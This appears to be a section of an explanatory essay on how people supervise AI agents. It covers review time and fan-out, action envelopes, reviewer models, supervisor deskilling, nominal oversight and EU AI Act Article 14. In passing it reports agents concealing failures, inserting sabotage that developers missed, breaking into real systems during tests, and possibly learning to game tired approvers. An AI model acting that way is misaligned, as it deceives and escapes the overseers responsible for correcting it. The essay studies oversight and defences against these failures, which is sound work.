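Reviewing finished work requires a reliable picture of what the agent did. An operator could see a robot arm through a camera. A Patriot crew's screen could show the wrong symbol, but it displayed the aircraft's position and movement in one place. An agent's state, by contrast, is scattered among files, running programs, outside services and a long conversation, and parts of it may change or disappear. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may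 conceal failures. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

People are also poor at noticing deliberate harm. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted malicious code. Supervisors therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent, such as test results and a list of changed files. This evidence is easier to get for code than for most other work. Anthropic suggests that people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine and finance, where checking the output can take much more effort.

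### The boundary of operation

An AI agent is confined by software settings rather than by map coordinates, as in a kill box, or by a cable, as with a tethered vehicle. The agent and its user may both miss a mistake in those settings. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during four tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulations but had accidentally left the test environments connected to the internet.

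The boundary has to be enforced even when the model has been told where it is. Somebody has to check the enforcement before the agent starts, much as a range officer checks a firing range.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of how far human attention will stretch:

FO = NT/IT + 1

The table uses two values for neglect time (NT), Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds and the 45 minutes that one turn in a thousand exceeded. For interaction time (IT), it uses an assumed review time.

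| What the developer does after each turn | Review time | Fan-out, 45-second turns | Fan-out, 45-minute turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the result | 10 seconds | 5.5 | 271 |
| Reads a summary and replies | 30 seconds | 2.5 | 91 |
| Reads the main changes | 5 minutes | 1.15 | 10 |
| Reviews and tests everything | 1 hour | 1.01 | 1.75 |

A fan-out of 271 is unrealistic because nobody can judge 45 minutes of an agent's work in ten seconds. In the formula, review time does not depend on the amount of work. That is reasonable for a robot that drives to a marked spot, since confirming its arrival takes no longer after a long drive than after a short one, but when an agent writes code, more work leaves the reviewer with more to read.

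Long and colleagues cite estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, and that a concentrating person reads 20 to 40. At the middle of each range, one minute of an agent's writing takes 170/30, or about 5.7, minutes to read. The fan-out is then

1/5.7 + 1 ≈ 1.2

however long the agent works. An agent that spent much of its time running tests would leave less to read, so its user could supervise more of them.

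In practice, people supervise more agents than this. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. The most common number was three at once. At a fan-out of 3, a person spends half as long checking each agent as the agent spends working. If the agents wrote code the whole time, developers would have time to read 15 of every 170 lines, or about 9%. For the rest, they would have to rely on tests, summaries or trust.

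The need for review also limits how much work gets finished. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites research at Google in which the average change took about 60 minutes of active attention between going out for review and submission. That figure is not specific to agents, but if an agent prepared such a change in 15 minutes and the hour of attention stayed the same, the fan-out would be 15/60 + 1 = 1.25. The developer could then finish at most one change an hour, even if the agent worked twice as fast. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of code from five agents in popular projects, also concludes that human review is becoming the bottleneck, although it found security warning signs no more often in the agents' code than in people's.

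The 45-second figure is also a doubtful measure of neglect time. It measures how long the agent was active, which is closer to the "activity time" in Olsen and Wood's version of the formula in *Fan-out*. An agent can delete the wrong file in the first five seconds of a turn, so a user can't safely look away for the full 45 seconds. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises older fan-out models for combining what a robot can do with how people behave, which makes their predictions too optimistic. Anthropic's figure has the same problem, because it depends partly on the tasks users set and how often they interrupted.

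Switching between agents also takes time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that the time operators took to regain their grasp of the situation reduced their capacity by 36%, even in a highly automated system where they stepped in only for exceptions. The same reduction would lower the table's 5.5 to 3.5. The formula also assumes the agents work independently, but two coding agents may edit the same file or depend on each other's results.

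Better displays help with some of this. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and dashboard for parallel agents and tested them with 16 developers. With the tools, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The study was small and the tasks short, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that a company could have each person supervise more agents without improving anyone's ability to judge the work.

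### Limits set in advance

People who can't follow every action can still decide beforehand which actions to allow, as commanders do with rules of engagement. For urgent decisions in software security, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope". An accountable person defines a class of reversible actions, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for a limited time. Within the envelope, the AI system acts at once, a supervisor can veto or halt it, and someone later checks a sample of what it did. An action outside the envelope needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the system can't take it.

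The proposal adapts deciding and acting, the last two functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four-function model. Ghanem sets the highest permitted level of autonomy for each kind of action according to how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. The table shows some of the results.

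| Action | Person's position | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rank security alerts | Out of the loop | The system changes nothing outside the list of alerts |
| Block an address temporarily | On the loop | The block expires automatically |
| Change the code that checks passwords | In the loop | The reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's reasons |
| Change what the software is supposed to do | A person decides | AI may only draft the change |

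Ghanem cites the four-function model, so that link is documented. The envelope resembles rules of engagement, but this is weaker evidence of influence because Ghanem presents the envelope as a response to the speed of machines.

A DARPA contest suggests that software can work well without an operator when the task is bounded and the answers can be checked. The 2025 final of the agency's AI Cyber Challenge prohibited human involvement, so it rewarded engineers for doing without a human, as DARPA's desert races had. According to Ghanem, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. The organisers had set the limits of the task and could check the results, so the contest's design already included most of what an operator would have contributed.

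Ghanem also predicts that when an agent takes many actions, checking a sample will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Whether it does depends heavily on the sample. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, a tired approver who catches 5% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, would stop one every two days. An auditor who examines 50 actions at random and recognises 90% of the dangerous ones would find 10 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.45 a day. That is almost as many, but the auditor would find them only after they had happened. The main protection must therefore come from the envelope, which keeps dangerous actions out of reach or makes them easy to undo.

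A good envelope may be as hard to write as good rules of engagement, and the Patriot's self-defence rule did not protect the Tornado.

A second AI model could check what an agent does, provided it doesn't have the same blind spots. Ghanem suggests measuring this with a ratio:

ρ = E / (F × M)

- F is the share of the agent's output that contains a flaw.
- M is the share of flaws from other sources that the reviewing model misses.
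- E is the share of the agent's output that contains a flaw and still passes review.

If 10% of an agent's changes have flaws and the reviewer normally misses 20% of flaws, 2% of the changes should pass review with a flaw. If 5% do, ρ is 2.5, and the reviewer is missing half of this agent's flaws. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues in which more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a second model may provide less protection than it seems to.

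*The End of Code Review* (2026) is more optimistic and predicts that automatic sign-off, based on tests, security scans and records of the agent's reasoning, will replace human approval except where a named person must bear legal responsibility. *Beyond Code Generation* argues that if one model writes the code and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. It also argues that people need not read every line and that the amount of review should match the risk. That seems the better policy, at least until someone has measured ρ for the models in question.

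The Defense Science Board's objection to treating autonomy as a ladder also applies to AI agents. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of defence surveillance systems, for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. The researchers rate an agent's authority separately from the human oversight around it, and stress that a higher level is not inherently better. The organisation's safeguards need to be adequate for the authority it has given the agent.

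### How supervising agents may weaken the supervisor

Advance limits still need someone to write them, revise them and notice when they fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually makes people worse at this kind of oversight. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Tests cannot reveal every mistake that a flexible agent might make, so a person has to supervise it while it works.
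2. To supervise well, a person needs to know the work, understand what the agent is doing and be willing to doubt it.
3. People maintain these abilities by doing the work and thinking it through, which the agent now does for them.
4. The longer they supervise, the less able they are to do it well.
5. If developers then train agents on these people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, because tired people approve them easily.

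Steps 2 to 4 apply Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to AI agents. Step 5 goes beyond that argument, because an agent trained on approvals could adapt to an inattentive operator, which a chemical plant does not do.

The evidence for lasting harm is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, and reports from developers who felt distant from the code they had to review. But writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent, and feeling distant from code does not prove a loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, which looks more like tiredness or habit than lost knowledge. The training loop in step 5 is a prediction, but Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible for anyone who stops writing code, and waiting for firm proof would be risky if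 the skills take years to rebuild.

People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan with many steps and authorise the agent's actions. That makes adapting harder, although it doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations may not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much.

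The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and reviewing related actions together instead of one at a time. A supervisor could also record a judgement before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant known errors to see whether supervisors caught them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring supervisors in this way is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

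### A human to take the blame

An organisation may want a human in the loop even if that person can't supervise anything, because it then has someone to blame. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studied policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

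The law can give organisations another reason to add a person to an automated process. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Adding a person may therefore let an organisation avoid the duties that come with those protections, and outsiders may learn little about what the person does.

Adding a person also does not reliably improve a decision. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. Human reviewers could therefore make more decisions worse as AI improves. However, an average over many kinds of decision does not settle whether someone should be able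 to stop an agent from deleting a database.

The charge that human oversight is nominal is stronger when reviewers have little time for each decision. Under the Pentagon's new software rules, a developer who must approve 50 changes in a morning is mostly there to take the blame, while one who has an afternoon to examine a single change can reasonably answer for it.

Ghanem suggests several ways to tell whether human reviewers are really reviewing. An employer can compare the time they take with the time they need, count how many planted faults they catch, and check whether they ever overrule a system known to make mistakes, since a reviewer who never does is probably not reviewing. Ghanem also defends accountability, because people who expect to justify a decision behave differently. That is a good reason to name a responsible person, provided they have the time and authority to refuse.

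### Intervening instead of approving

Anthropic's answer to many of these problems is that people don't need to approve every action if they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". Its February study offers some support from the company's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

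Claude itself judged whether those tasks had succeeded, and the model and the product were also improving, so the figures do not show that fewer interventions caused the better results. They also do not show whether users intervened less because the agent needed less correction or because they had stopped noticing its mistakes.

The general argument is still strong, because most of an agent's actions are easy to undo and few people read a long series of prompts carefully. But unlike approval, intervention only works if the person is watching or the agent alerts them, they understand the problem quickly, and the harm is reversible or still some way off. A developer who isn't watching while an agent edits a test copy can intervene an hour later with little harm done, but an hour is too late if the agent is sending emails to customers.

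If people had to approve only the few irreversible actions and could intervene in the rest, they would get few enough prompts to read each one properly. This would also resemble Ghanem's scheme, in which reversibility is the most important criterion. The approach only works, though, if a person or software can recognise an irreversible action before it happens.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to human oversight. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The developer can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

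As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

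Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Arkin's governor also needed two people to permit a shot it had blocked, but this similarity is not evidence that the EU borrowed a military rule. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

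As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment published on 24 July, which came into force three days later, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered by the 2027 date.

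Many agents will fall outside it even then, because the Act regulates uses more than technologies. An agent that fixes a hotel's booking software could do a lot of damage but probably would not count as high-risk, whereas one that ranks job applicants probably would.

For agents that do fall under Article 14, some requirements will be hard to meet. Monitoring requires a visible state, which agents often lack. Awareness of automation bias may not help much. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which the bias affected experts as well as beginners and resisted training. A safe halt is harder for an agent than for a robot arm that can stop where it is. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, some records may be in both places and others in neither. The developer would need to make sure the agent could finish or undo the step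 before stopping.
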